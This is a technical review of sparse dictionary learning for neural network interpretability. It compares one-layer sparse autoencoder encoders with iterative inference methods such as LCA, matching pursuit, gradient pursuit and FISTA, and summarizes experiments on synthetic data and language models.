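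With the 120-degree atoms and the input φ1 + φ2, each of the encoder's first two latents outputs 0.5 instead of 1. If the strengths are 1 and 0.4, the pre-activations are 0.8 and −0.1, so the encoder misses the second feature. With a small enough penalty λ, the LCA finds both features in each case but underestimates each strength by 2λ.

O'Neill and colleagues write out the proof for a ReLU without a bias and note that it also holds with a bias. A bias cannot help because an encoder can reproduce several strengths of a feature exactly only if its bias is zero.

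A similar argument works for JumpReLU, gated and TopK encoders, because each computes the strength of an active latent from a single row of weights. If two inputs contain atom i at the same strength and atom j at different strengths, all large enough for the right latents to be active, then latent i should give the same output for both. This requires wᵢᵀφⱼ to be zero, which leads to the same contradiction as before. So even when TopK selects the right latents, it cannot always give them the right strengths.

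### Exact probabilities from one projection

The rank argument is about recovering exact feature strengths from noiseless inputs. With noise, even an ideal method can give only the probability that a feature is present. Proposition 4.1 of Vafaii and colleagues is about this probability.

In their model, each feature is either absent (zⱼ = 0) or present (zⱼ = 1), independently of the others, with probability πⱼ of being present. The input is Φz plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Features don't vary in strength when present, so the length of an atom determines how strongly it stands out from the noise. If atom i is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, then no weights w, bias b and function f make f(wᵀx + b) equal the probability that feature i is present given x, for every x.

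For two atoms, the proof needs only one formula. Let aⱼ be the evidence for feature j when considered alone:

aⱼ = log(πⱼ/(1 − πⱼ)) + φⱼᵀx − ½‖φⱼ‖²

The log-odds of feature 1, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, increase fastest in the direction

φ1 + [S(a₂ − φ1ᵀφ2) − S(a₂)] φ2

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the input makes it clear that feature 2 is present or clear that it is absent, the bracket is close to zero and the direction is φ1. If feature 2 is uncertain, the bracket moves away from zero, and for a positive overlap the direction tilts away from φ2. This is explaining away, and its size depends on the input.

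A function of wᵀx + b cannot behave this way. Its output changes only when the input moves along w, so its direction of fastest increase is always parallel to w. With more than two atoms, each competitor adds a similar term, which depends on how much the presence of feature 1 changes that competitor's expected activity.

How far the direction turns depends on the noise. For two atoms of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, the bracket never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude, so one fixed row could do quite well. If the noise is a tenth as large, the bracket varies from almost 0 to almost −1. The best direction for detecting feature 1 is then sometimes φ1 and sometimes close to φ1 − φ2.

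The proposition applies to ReLU, JumpReLU, gated encoders whose two parts share weights, and BatchTopK (including its Matryoshka version) with the fixed threshold used after training. For almost every dictionary, it applies to every latent. It does not apply to TopK, because whether a latent fires depends on all the other pre-activations, so its output is not a function of one projection. It also does not apply to gated encoders with separate weights for detection and strength, because they use two projections per latent. This does not mean that either of these encoders computes the right probability.

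In the same paper, Vafaii and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their iterative method for approximate inference comes closer on average to the exact probabilities than any encoder with one projection per latent. For atoms of equal length, the result holds if that length is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. When features stand out more strongly from the noise, the method can have several local optima, one for each competing explanation, and the proof no longer applies. The proof therefore does not cover some of the cases with the least noise, where the rows of a one-layer encoder would need to turn the most.

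They calculate the difference for the rain and the sprinkler. The input has two numbers, the wetness of the lawn and the wetness of the roof. Rain adds 2 to the lawn and 3 to the roof, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table compares two inputs with a lawn wetness of 2. The roof wetness is 1.5 in the first, which is equally likely with or without rain, and 3 in the second.

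| Method | Rain, neutral roof | Sprinkler, neutral roof | Rain, wet roof | Sprinkler, wet roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| Iterative inference | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Best single projection | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

The single-projection encoder in this comparison is a numerical optimum with freely chosen response functions, so poor training does not explain its errors. Its row for the sprinkler points 20 degrees away from the lawn axis, so a wet roof always counts against the sprinkler. The resulting probability for the sprinkler is too low when the roof is neutral and too high when the roof is wet.

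Iterative inference is not exact either, because it treats the two causes as independent once the input is known. Averaged over all inputs, its divergence from the exact probabilities is 0.0085 nats (a unit of information), while the one-layer encoder's is 0.0216 nats, about two and a half times as large. Both are small because in most cases neither cause is present, so there is little to explain away.

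### Where the gap closes

The proofs show that a gap exists but not how large it is, and under some conditions it is zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best solutions of the sparse coding objective without restricting the encoder. It derives an equation for the best code that contains the raw matches, a ReLU and the same lateral inhibition as in the LCA. If the atoms are perpendicular, the inhibition disappears and a standard one-layer encoder is enough, but a dictionary can have at most M perpendicular atoms.

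Dorrell also cites Cui and colleagues (2026), who study features whose overlaps are all zero or negative, a condition that allows up to 2M atoms. They show recovery when the features are extremely sparse, as with the 120-degree atoms when only one is active.

If the dictionary contains M perpendicular atoms and their negatives, a tied ReLU encoder with a bias of −λ finds the best code for every input, however many dimensions are active. This is consistent with the rank argument, which requires every pair of features to be recoverable. An atom and its negative cancel when both are active, so no method could recover that pair. Dorrell concludes that an amortization gap remains in general.

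A one-layer encoder can also be accurate for most inputs without being exact for all of them. O'Neill and colleagues discuss two such results for shallow autoencoders, by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019). In both, the encoder identifies the active features with high probability if the weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a suitable random distribution. The impossibility proof, by contrast, requires success on every allowed code.

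A rough calculation shows that the number of errors depends strongly on how many features are active. Suppose 131,072 random atoms share 512 dimensions and every active feature has a strength of 1. The overlaps between atoms then have a standard deviation of about 0.044. If five features are active, the interference in an absent feature's raw match has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations above zero, so there are almost no errors.

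With 20 active features, the interference doubles to about 0.20, and the same threshold lets through roughly 750 false latents. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves about three false latents but misses about three of the 20 active features. Real dictionaries are harder in some ways, because feature strengths vary and related features often have similar atoms, but training can adjust the encoder's rows to the competitors that occur most often.

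A second layer can also remove the gap. Without noise, and with a very small penalty, the best code for the three-atom dictionary is

- z₁ = max(x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0)
- z₂ = max(x₂ − 1.33x₁, 0)
- z₃ = min(x₁/0.6, x₂/0.8)

The first two are ordinary ReLU latents. The third is a minimum, which no single ReLU can compute, but adding one hidden unit, h = max(x₁/0.6 − x₂/0.8, 0), is enough, because z₃ = x₁/0.6 − h. For the mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5, where x = (1.3, 0.4), these formulas give exactly (1, 0, 0.5). Closing the gap therefore does not require iteration at run time. An amortized encoder with more layers can also reduce it, as can a network whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. Gregor and LeCun introduced the latter approach in 2010.

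### Tests on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues measured these differences on artificial data, for which they knew the true dictionary and codes. Most of their tests used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by matching learned features one-to-one with true ones and averaging the size of the correlations. A perfect score on this measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1. Correlation does not depend on scale, so shrinking all the strengths by the same factor does not lower the score.

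In the first test, the researchers trained a one-layer encoder and several multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have an additional hidden layer, directly on the true codes. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The training used no dictionary or sparsity penalty, so neither could have caused this difference, which makes it the clearest evidence that the architecture matters.

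They repeated the test, for known codes only, with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions, using 500,000 examples. The MLPs won again, by a slightly larger margin. MLPs with 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units all overtook the one-layer encoder after about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations.

In the second test, every method used the true dictionary. The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and iterative optimization that started from the encoder's output scored highest. Part of the iterative method's lead may come from its objective. According to the paper, that objective included a sparsity penalty, while the encoders minimized only the reconstruction error. With more atoms than dimensions, reconstruction error alone does not favor the sparse code. The MLPs and the one-layer encoder had the same objective, so this problem does not affect the comparison between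 them.

In the third test, each method learned both the dictionary and the codes from 1,024 training examples. Full sparse coding, which also used iterative inference during training, recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods. It used about as much compute as an MLP with 256 hidden units. Full sparse coding and the MLPs recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the sparse autoencoder did.

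Sparse coding also beat the sparse autoencoder for almost all other combinations of the numbers of features, dimensions and active features. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing, the theory behind the uniqueness conditions above, predicts that recovery is possible. This is what we would expect if the encoder were the obstacle, since no method can do well where the input does not determine the code. When some features were much more common than others, scores for learning both parts fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

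The size of sparse coding's lead is uncertain for two reasons. The paper describes the active strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half of them would be negative. An encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative values, but sparse coding as the paper defines it can, which may exaggerate the lead. However, the researchers used a basic gradient method for sparse coding. A classical solver, least angle regression, gave better codes and dictionaries than any of their own implementations, so the main tests probably understate what iterative inference can do.

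The third test also applied iterative optimization to the dictionary that the sparse autoencoder had learned. This optimization recovered the codes about as well as the autoencoder's own encoder did, even though the same kind of optimization had scored highest with the true dictionary. Better inference after training could not make up for the errors in the learned dictionary.

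## Matching pursuit and other greedy encoders

Iterative shrinkage-thresholding and the LCA adjust all the strengths together. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993 for signal processing, builds the code one atom at a time. It needs only the dictionary, not a trained encoder.

The algorithm starts with a code of zero and a residual r equal to the input. It then repeats these steps:

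1. Compute the match φᵢᵀr of every atom with the residual, and choose the atom j with the largest match.
2. Add φⱼᵀr to the strength zⱼ.
3. Subtract (φⱼᵀr)φⱼ from the residual.

Matching pursuit stops after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough. The original version compares matches by size, regardless of sign, and allows negative strengths. The non-negative version chooses only among positive matches and stops when none are left.

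For the input φ3 in the three-atom example, the algorithm selects φ3 and assigns it a strength of 1, which leaves a residual of zero. It also recovers φ3 exactly at strengths of 0.8 and 1.2, where the JumpReLU encoder with a fixed threshold failed.

Because atoms have length 1, each subtraction leaves the residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen. The squared length of the residual falls by the square of the strength just added, so the reconstruction never gets worse. If strengths can be negative as well as positive, the residual eventually shrinks to whatever part of the input the dictionary cannot represent.

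### Explaining away in one direction

Subtracting an atom is a form of explaining away. When the algorithm gives atom j a strength of zⱼ, the match of every other atom i falls by φᵢᵀφⱼ zⱼ. In the LCA, unit j inhibits unit i by the same amount.

Matching pursuit never withdraws a choice or lowers its strength in response to later ones, although each choice reduces the matches of those that follow. In the LCA, by contrast, all active units inhibit one another until the network settles, so a unit that turns on early can turn off again.

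Suppose that φ1 and φ2 are both present at strength 1, so x = (1, 1). The matches are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the algorithm chooses φ3, which is not present. φ3 accounts for 98% of the input's squared length. The residual is (0.16, −0.12), so the non-negative version next adds φ1 at strength 0.16. No positive match remains, so it stops with strengths (0.16, 0, 1.4) and misses φ2. The signed version takes one more step and gives φ2 a strength of −0.12. This makes its reconstruction perfect, even though the true strength of φ2 is 1.

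Greedy selection only partly explains the error, because sparse coding would also wrongly choose φ3. Two active atoms among three in a plane are not uniquely recoverable. The exact code with the smallest sum of strengths is (0.25, 0, 1.25), with a total of 1.5, whereas the true code, (1, 1, 0), has a total of 2.

The earlier mixture of φ1 at strength 1 and φ3 at strength 0.5 shows greedy error more clearly, because sparse coding selects the right atoms for it. Matching pursuit correctly selects φ1 first but gives it a strength of 1.3, because the match includes 0.3 from φ3. Subtracting this contribution leaves (0, 0.4), which matches φ2 at 0.4 and φ3 at 0.32. The algorithm therefore adds φ2 and ends at (1.3, 0.4, 0). This code reconstructs the input perfectly, but it omits φ3 and includes φ2, which is not in the mixture. TopK with k = 2 selected the right atoms for the same input but overestimated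 their strengths.

Matching pursuit works better when one feature is much stronger than the others, because the weak features then add little to the strong one's match. For φ1 at strength 2 and φ2 at strength 0.2, it recovers both exactly, while sparse coding wrongly returns the smallest-sum code, (1.85, 0, 0.25). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, found that greedy subtraction suited the activations of language models, in which feature strengths fall off steeply. The differences between methods were smaller in vision encoders, where the strengths were more even.

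### Refitting the strengths

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses atoms by the same rule, but after each choice it refits the strengths of all the atoms chosen so far to minimize the squared error. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen atom, not just the latest one.

When the first two of the three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart are active at strength 1, non-negative matching pursuit reaches (0.5, 0.75, 0) after two steps. It then has to return to each atom repeatedly to approach the true strengths. Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the same two atoms but obtains (1, 1, 0) as soon as it refits their strengths together.

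Refitting can lower the strength of an atom chosen earlier, but it does not replace that atom with another. For the mixture of φ1 and φ3, the algorithm still chooses φ1 and φ2. These are perpendicular, so refitting leaves their strengths at 1.3 and 0.4.

| Method | Code for φ3 | Code for φ1 + φ2 | Code for φ1 + 0.5φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True code | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Matching pursuit, non-negative | (0, 0, 1) | (0.16, 0, 1.4) | (1.3, 0.4, 0) |
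| Orthogonal matching pursuit, non-negative | (0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | (1.3, 0.4, 0) |
| Exact code with the smallest sum | (0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | (1, 0, 0.5) |

An exact refit means solving a system of equations at every step, which is awkward on the graphics processors that run neural networks. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single gradient step on the strengths of the chosen atoms. The gradient g comes from matches the algorithm has already computed. If c is the sum of the chosen atoms weighted by g, and r is the current residual, the step size that reduces the error most is cᵀr/cᵀc.

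For the input φ1 + φ2, gradient pursuit also reaches (0.16, 0, 1.4) after two steps. The third step lowers the strength of φ3 from 1.4 to 1.304, and further steps bring the code toward (0.25, 0, 1.25).

Iterative hard thresholding depends less on its early choices. Each step corrects all the strengths using the residual and then keeps only the k largest, so a later step can replace an atom chosen earlier. With k = 2 and a step size of 0.5, it converges to the true code for the mixture of φ1 and φ3. Vompa builds this procedure into an SAE with learned step sizes. The number of steps does not depend on the number of active atoms, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step for each.

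Pursuit therefore needs a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. Each step takes about as much computation as a full pass through a one-layer encoder, so a code with 40 active atoms takes the equivalent of about 40 passes, one after another.

### Gradient pursuit in place of a trained encoder

A pursuit algorithm can use any dictionary, including one from a trained SAE. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes an experiment in which Lewis Smith kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit. He calls this inference-time optimization. The original encoders were of the early ReLU type, trained with an L1 penalty.

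Smith measured how well a language model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations. In a one-layer model, gradient pursuit generally preserved significantly more of the model's performance than the trained encoder at the same average number of active latents. A random dictionary of the same size performed very badly, so the learned atoms were essential. Results were similar at other sites and in larger models.

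The best dictionary in the experiment came from an SAE that had averaged 99 active latents per input. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit used only a few atoms. In a simpler check, Smith kept only the 20 largest activations of an SAE trained with about 100, and this also outperformed an SAE trained to use about 20. Strong pressure toward sparsity had apparently damaged the dictionary itself, so changing the encoder afterward could not fix the problem.

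Gradient pursuit improves the reconstruction partly through its choice of latents, not only by adjusting weak activations. It beat two alternatives that adjusted only the strengths of the encoder's activations. In one, the encoder chose the latents and an optimizer refitted their strengths. In the other, a learned scale corrected the encoder's shrinkage.

Better reconstruction need not make the activations easier to interpret. For one feature that Smith examined, the two methods gave similar activations when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. He inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but he did not make a systematic blind comparison. Comparing the methods by their number of active latents may also favor pursuit, because ReLU encoders produce many tiny activations that add to the count but contribute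 little to the reconstruction.

### Dictionaries made of sampled activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, removed gradient descent from dictionary learning as well. ITDA builds a dictionary out of activation vectors from the language model. It tries to reconstruct each new activation by matching pursuit, using the atoms already in the dictionary. If the squared error is above a threshold, it scales the activation to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary.

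The method needs about 1% of the data and training time of an ordinary SAE. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on one consumer graphics card, using a million activations collected beforehand.

ITDA's reconstructions were usually worse than those of the best SAEs. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend it mainly where training SAEs would cost too much.

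Each atom is labeled with the text and the token (word or word fragment) that produced it. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an atom sampled at the word "surprising" responded most strongly to expressions of surprise. Another, sampled at the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, responded most strongly to text about helping students, so the token alone would have been misleading. Leask and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often the labels are useful.

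The labels also allow comparisons between models, because two dictionaries can contain activations from the same token in the same text. Using the proportion of shared entries to find corresponding layers in separately trained copies of GPT-2 gave 88% accuracy for the small model and 89% for the medium one, compared with 69% and 61% for centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure.

However, a sampled dictionary describes a network's features poorly if activations are sums of several features, because its atoms are then sums too. When φ1 and φ2 are both active at strength 1, ITDA might add (0.71, 0.71) to its dictionary, a mixture that matches neither. Pursuit could then reconstruct similar inputs well with one atom, without separating the two features.

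### Training through the pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) trains the dictionary and the pursuit together. Its matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE) unrolls the algorithm, treating each step as a layer of a neural network. The choice of an atom provides no gradient, but the strengths and residuals do, so gradient descent can adjust each chosen atom according to its own contribution and the residual it leaves for later steps. The encoder and decoder share weights, so there is no separate encoder to train.

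The researchers designed the MP-SAE with hierarchical concepts in mind, such as "animal" with "dog" and "bird" below it. Earlier work had found that language models tend to represent a parent and its children in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

φᵢᵀφⱼ = 0 whenever atoms i and j belong to different levels

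The atoms for "dog" and "bird" may then overlap with each other but not with the atom for "animal".

Matching pursuit encourages this structure because it removes the chosen direction before it looks for the next atom. After it removes "animal", the residual contains the information that distinguishes a dog from a bird. The residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, but the next atom may not be. For x = φ1 + φ2, the algorithm chose φ3 and then φ1, which overlap by 0.6. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), which also uses a matching pursuit encoder, therefore goes too far in claiming that the method cannot select two competing atoms.

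To test the idea, Costa and colleagues generated data from 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were parents, and three of these had three children each. A child could be active only with its parent, and never with a sibling. The researchers started with perpendicular features, then increased the overlap within each level. They compared the MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

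At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered all the features and their strengths. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, in which the atom for a child also includes the parent's direction, so the parent's own latent responds too weakly when the child is present. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this but distorted the overlaps between siblings. At an overlap of 0.6, the MP-SAE recovered the structure only partially, and at 0.9 all the methods did poorly.

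These results provide limited evidence about the amortization gap, because a one-layer encoder could have computed every code exactly. There were as many dimensions as features, and no feature was a combination of the others. The absorption must therefore have come from training, probably because representing a child and its parent with one latent makes the code sparser. The researchers also held the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true value, while the MP-SAE could keep adding atoms until the residual was small or its choice of atoms stopped changing. So the experiment does not separate the effect of pursuit from that of removing the sparsity target.

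### Overlapping dictionaries and composite atoms

On activations from four pretrained vision models, the MP-SAE reconstructed more of the variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. Costa and colleagues also measured overlap between dictionary atoms with the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap, ignoring sign, between one atom and any group of r others. MP-SAE dictionaries had more overlap as a whole than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms active together for one input overlapped less.

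They found the same pattern in a small four-layer language model trained on children's stories. The MP-SAE's error kept falling when they used more than the 100 active latents it was trained with, whereas the error of a TopK SAE rose sharply beyond that number. Researchers can therefore choose the MP-SAE's sparsity after training.

The MP-SAE's ability to use overlapping atoms is consistent with the theory of matching pursuit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 result by Peotta and Vandergheynst, who showed that the algorithm can identify the right atoms even in a dictionary with large overlaps, provided that the large overlaps occur only within small groups.

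In the same paper, Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,000 atoms on images of handwritten digits and allowed ten atoms per image. The MP-SAE again gave the best reconstructions. The first atoms it selected tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. They interpret this as a sign of hierarchy, from coarse to fine features.

It could also be a consequence of the greedy rule. At the first step, an atom that resembles a common combination of features, as φ3 resembles φ1 + φ2, reduces the error most. Training can create such composite atoms, with later steps correcting their errors. That would improve reconstruction whether or not the data have a hierarchy. The researchers present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying particular structures, not as a superior architecture. They warn that its assumptions may fit poorly where features are not hierarchical, and that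 a greedy algorithm does not guarantee the best overall code.

### A test on Gemma-2-2B

David Chanin tested the MP-SAE on a larger language model in December 2025. He trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens. Two MP-SAEs stopped when the residual fell below a threshold, with a limit of 300 or 400 steps, and averaged about 85 and 265 active latents. A third always took 85 steps. For comparison, he trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs with the same average numbers of active latents.

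The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best in every comparison, and the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed them worst. But the MP-SAEs did poorly in sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a known property of a text from only a few latents. On a collection of more than 140 datasets, they all scored notably lower than the other SAEs, both with one latent and with 16.

They also did much worse on a standard measure of feature absorption, even though Costa and colleagues had designed the architecture for hierarchical features. The Matryoshka SAEs, whose training specifically discourages absorption, did best.

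Chanin attributes both the better reconstruction and the worse features to the more flexible encoder, which gives training more ways to improve reconstruction without learning better features. One way is absorption, in which a single latent represents both a child feature and its parent, freeing a place in the code for another latent.

The MP-SAEs were also slow to train. They took about a day with the limits on steps and could take more than 100 hours without them, while a comparable ordinary SAE took about two hours on an Nvidia H100. Chanin at first attributed this to the steps being unable to run in parallel, then agreed with a reader that the total computation also grows with the number of steps. The version with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the one with a threshold and reconstructed slightly better.

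He concluded that MP-SAEs are interesting for architecture research but should not be the first choice for interpreting a language model. He did not consider the analysis rigorous, and it covers a single layer of one model. His implementation also let atom lengths change during training, and they fell below 1 in the sparser MP-SAEs. Subtracting (φⱼᵀr)φⱼ then removes only part of the matching component, so those models were not running standard matching pursuit. He was unsure whether this was a flaw or a useful way of coping with interference. He also allowed that the absorption measure might not work properly for this kind of encoder.

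### A test with known features

Without known features, it is hard to tell whether low probing scores reflect worse latents or a poor match between the method and the test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. An average of 34 features were active at a time. Some tended to occur together, and most belonged to hierarchies. They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples. They varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45 and repeated each setting with five random starting points.

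The results resembled those on Gemma. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest mean correlation coefficient between learned atoms and true features, despite their poor reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that MP-SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting "superposition noise", the interference from overlapping features, without learning the true features. They suggest this could explain why the simple encoder of an ordinary SAE is so hard to outperform despite its known theoretical limits. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* raises the similar concern that matching pursuit may learn duplicates of strong features and use them to fit noise.

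Dictionary size probably matters here. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features could not have their own atom. The benchmark has this shortage by design, because SAEs for language models are also thought to have fewer latents than there are features. The missing features' contribution to an input stays in the residual, and matching pursuit keeps selecting atoms that happen to fit it, as φ1 and φ2 did in the earlier example of a dictionary without φ3.

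Sparse coding recovered the codes better than an SAE did in synthetic tests by O'Neill and colleagues, but the true dictionary in those tests had only 16 features. Stronger inference may therefore help when the dictionary is large enough for all the features and hurt when many of them are missing.

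## Encoder and dictionary tested apart

Researchers have tested the one-layer encoder in two ways. In an encoder swap, they keep the dictionary of a trained SAE and compute the codes by another method. In iterative training, they use iterative inference from the start, so it also shapes the dictionary. A swap shows how much better the codes could be with an existing dictionary, but not what dictionary the SAE would have learned with a better encoder.

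Errors in the codes also distort the atoms during learning. If the three-atom dictionary is already correct and the input is φ3, the tied ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.1 outputs (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), which leaves an error x − Φz of (−0.44, −0.62). Because all three outputs are positive, gradient descent moves all three atoms and turns φ1 and φ2 away from φ3.

With the LCA's code, (0, 0, 0.9), only φ3 changes. The change points along φ3, so the length constraint cancels it and the dictionary stays correct. If we swapped the encoder only after the ReLU had distorted the atoms, the LCA would have to use the distorted atoms, and the dictionary would seem to be the only problem. Training also adjusts the encoder, so the distortion in a real SAE is probably smaller than in this example.

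### A faster iterative method

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used both kinds of experiment to find out why SAEs fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their iterative method was the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA), which Beck and Teboulle introduced in 2009. FISTA adds momentum to ISTA. Before each correction, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change:

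q = zₜ + m(zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

zₜ₊₁ = T(q + ηΦᵀ(x − Φq)), with threshold ηλ

The momentum m starts at 0 and rises toward 1 on a fixed schedule. FISTA minimizes the same objective as ISTA but guarantees faster convergence. After k steps, the objective is above its minimum by at most a constant divided by k², compared with a constant divided by k for ISTA.

Momentum helps most where the objective is nearly flat. For the input φ3, ISTA changes z₃ by only about 0.01 per step and needs 46 steps to turn off both wrong atoms. With the same step size and penalty, FISTA changes z₃ by 0.044 at step 15 and turns off the last wrong atom at step 17. The strength of φ3 then overshoots to 0.93 before settling at 0.9.

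### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial inputs from sets of 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. The feature directions were random. They used a compressed sensing formula to choose the number of input dimensions, so that recovering the features should be just possible. With 100 features, for example, each input had 47 dimensions.

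The test data had a compositional shift, meaning that all the features had appeared in training but some of their combinations had not. Whenever the first feature was active in training, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test data, they came from the second half. The researchers measured the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the inferred and true codes. They also trained a simple classifier on the codes to detect whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

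The three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart show how an encoder can fail this test. Suppose that in training φ1 and φ3 each occur only with φ2. The first latent can then use a row whose match is 1 with φ1, 0 with φ2 and −1 with φ3, and it outputs the right strength for every training input. But if φ1 and φ3 occur together at strength 1, their contributions cancel and the latent stays off. Iterative inference with the true dictionary finds both, because it does not depend on which pairs occurred together in training.

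A more powerful encoder can fail in the same way. In a test with three features in two dimensions, the researchers gave the encoder an extra layer of 256 units. Its codes became almost perfect for the pairs of features in the training data, but it still encoded inputs from the new pair as combinations from that data. Closing the amortization gap on the training data therefore does not guarantee good codes for other inputs.

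To confirm that the task was solvable, the researchers ran FISTA with the true dictionary, a setup they call the oracle. At every size tested, its MCC was at least 0.95 for familiar combinations and at least 0.83 for held-out ones. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out combinations was about 97%. In a separate test with up to 200 features, SAEs leveled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 even for familiar combinations, however many dimensions the inputs had.

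### Swapping the encoder after training

The researchers then ran FISTA on the dictionaries that the SAEs had learned. FISTA started from a code of zero in the frozen-decoder test and from the SAE's own code in the warm-start test. The objective is convex, so both versions reached the same result within 100 iterations, and the warm start could at most save some steps.

Neither version helped much. The SAEs' own codes and both sets of FISTA codes had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. When the researchers used FISTA to learn a dictionary from scratch, the MCC was about 0.75 to 0.95, except in the largest problems. The SAEs' atoms had the right lengths but often pointed in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor and that better inference cannot compensate for it.

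Their SAEs were poor examples of sparse coding, however. With 100 features, 10 of them active, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders turned on about 90% of their latents. The sparsity penalty was 0.0001 in SAE training, compared with 0.1 in FISTA. The researchers varied FISTA's penalty to check whether this mismatch explained the result, but doing so could not correct dictionary atoms that an SAE had learned under a weak penalty. Some of the SAEs' poor performance may therefore come from the training settings rather than from one-layer encoders in general.

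TopK, which sets the number of active latents directly, learned a much better dictionary. With 100 features, its atoms had an average overlap of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on the held-out combinations. In another experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. This is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the encoder can become the main obstacle once the dictionary is good.

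The results for large dictionaries are harder to interpret because the researchers used only 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature was active in about five examples on average. Dictionary learning with FISTA also did badly at this size, with an MCC of about 0.3, possibly more because of the shortage of examples than the number of features.

The dictionary was wrong, but the encoder's choice of latents also did harm. With 5,000 features, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents per input, and fewer than 1% of them corresponded to features that were present. TopK activated the right number of latents but chose the right features only 3% of the time. Refitting the strengths of the chosen latents made the codes worse.

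The conclusion in the conference proceedings abstract differs from the one in the full text. In the abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame amortization and report that iterative inference "substantially improves" performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. An appendix to the full text offers some support for this, since the swaps reported there close part of the gap. With 5,000 features and the best penalty for FISTA, a swap raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle reached about 0.95. In that case, better inference closed about a fifth of the gap, and closing the rest required a better dictionary.

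### Refining the codes of language-model SAEs

Swaps on language models have also given mixed results. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with semi-amortized versions, which refine the encoder's output for each input, and non-amortized versions. They report that relying less on amortization significantly reduced several problems, including dead latents, latents active on too many inputs, and feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one feature.

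Vafaii and colleagues list exceptions in the same work. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed how well their latents detected known concepts. Non-amortized ISTA made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and produced more dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. But on Pythia-160M, less amortized inference made the latents more selective and generally more effective for changing the model's output.

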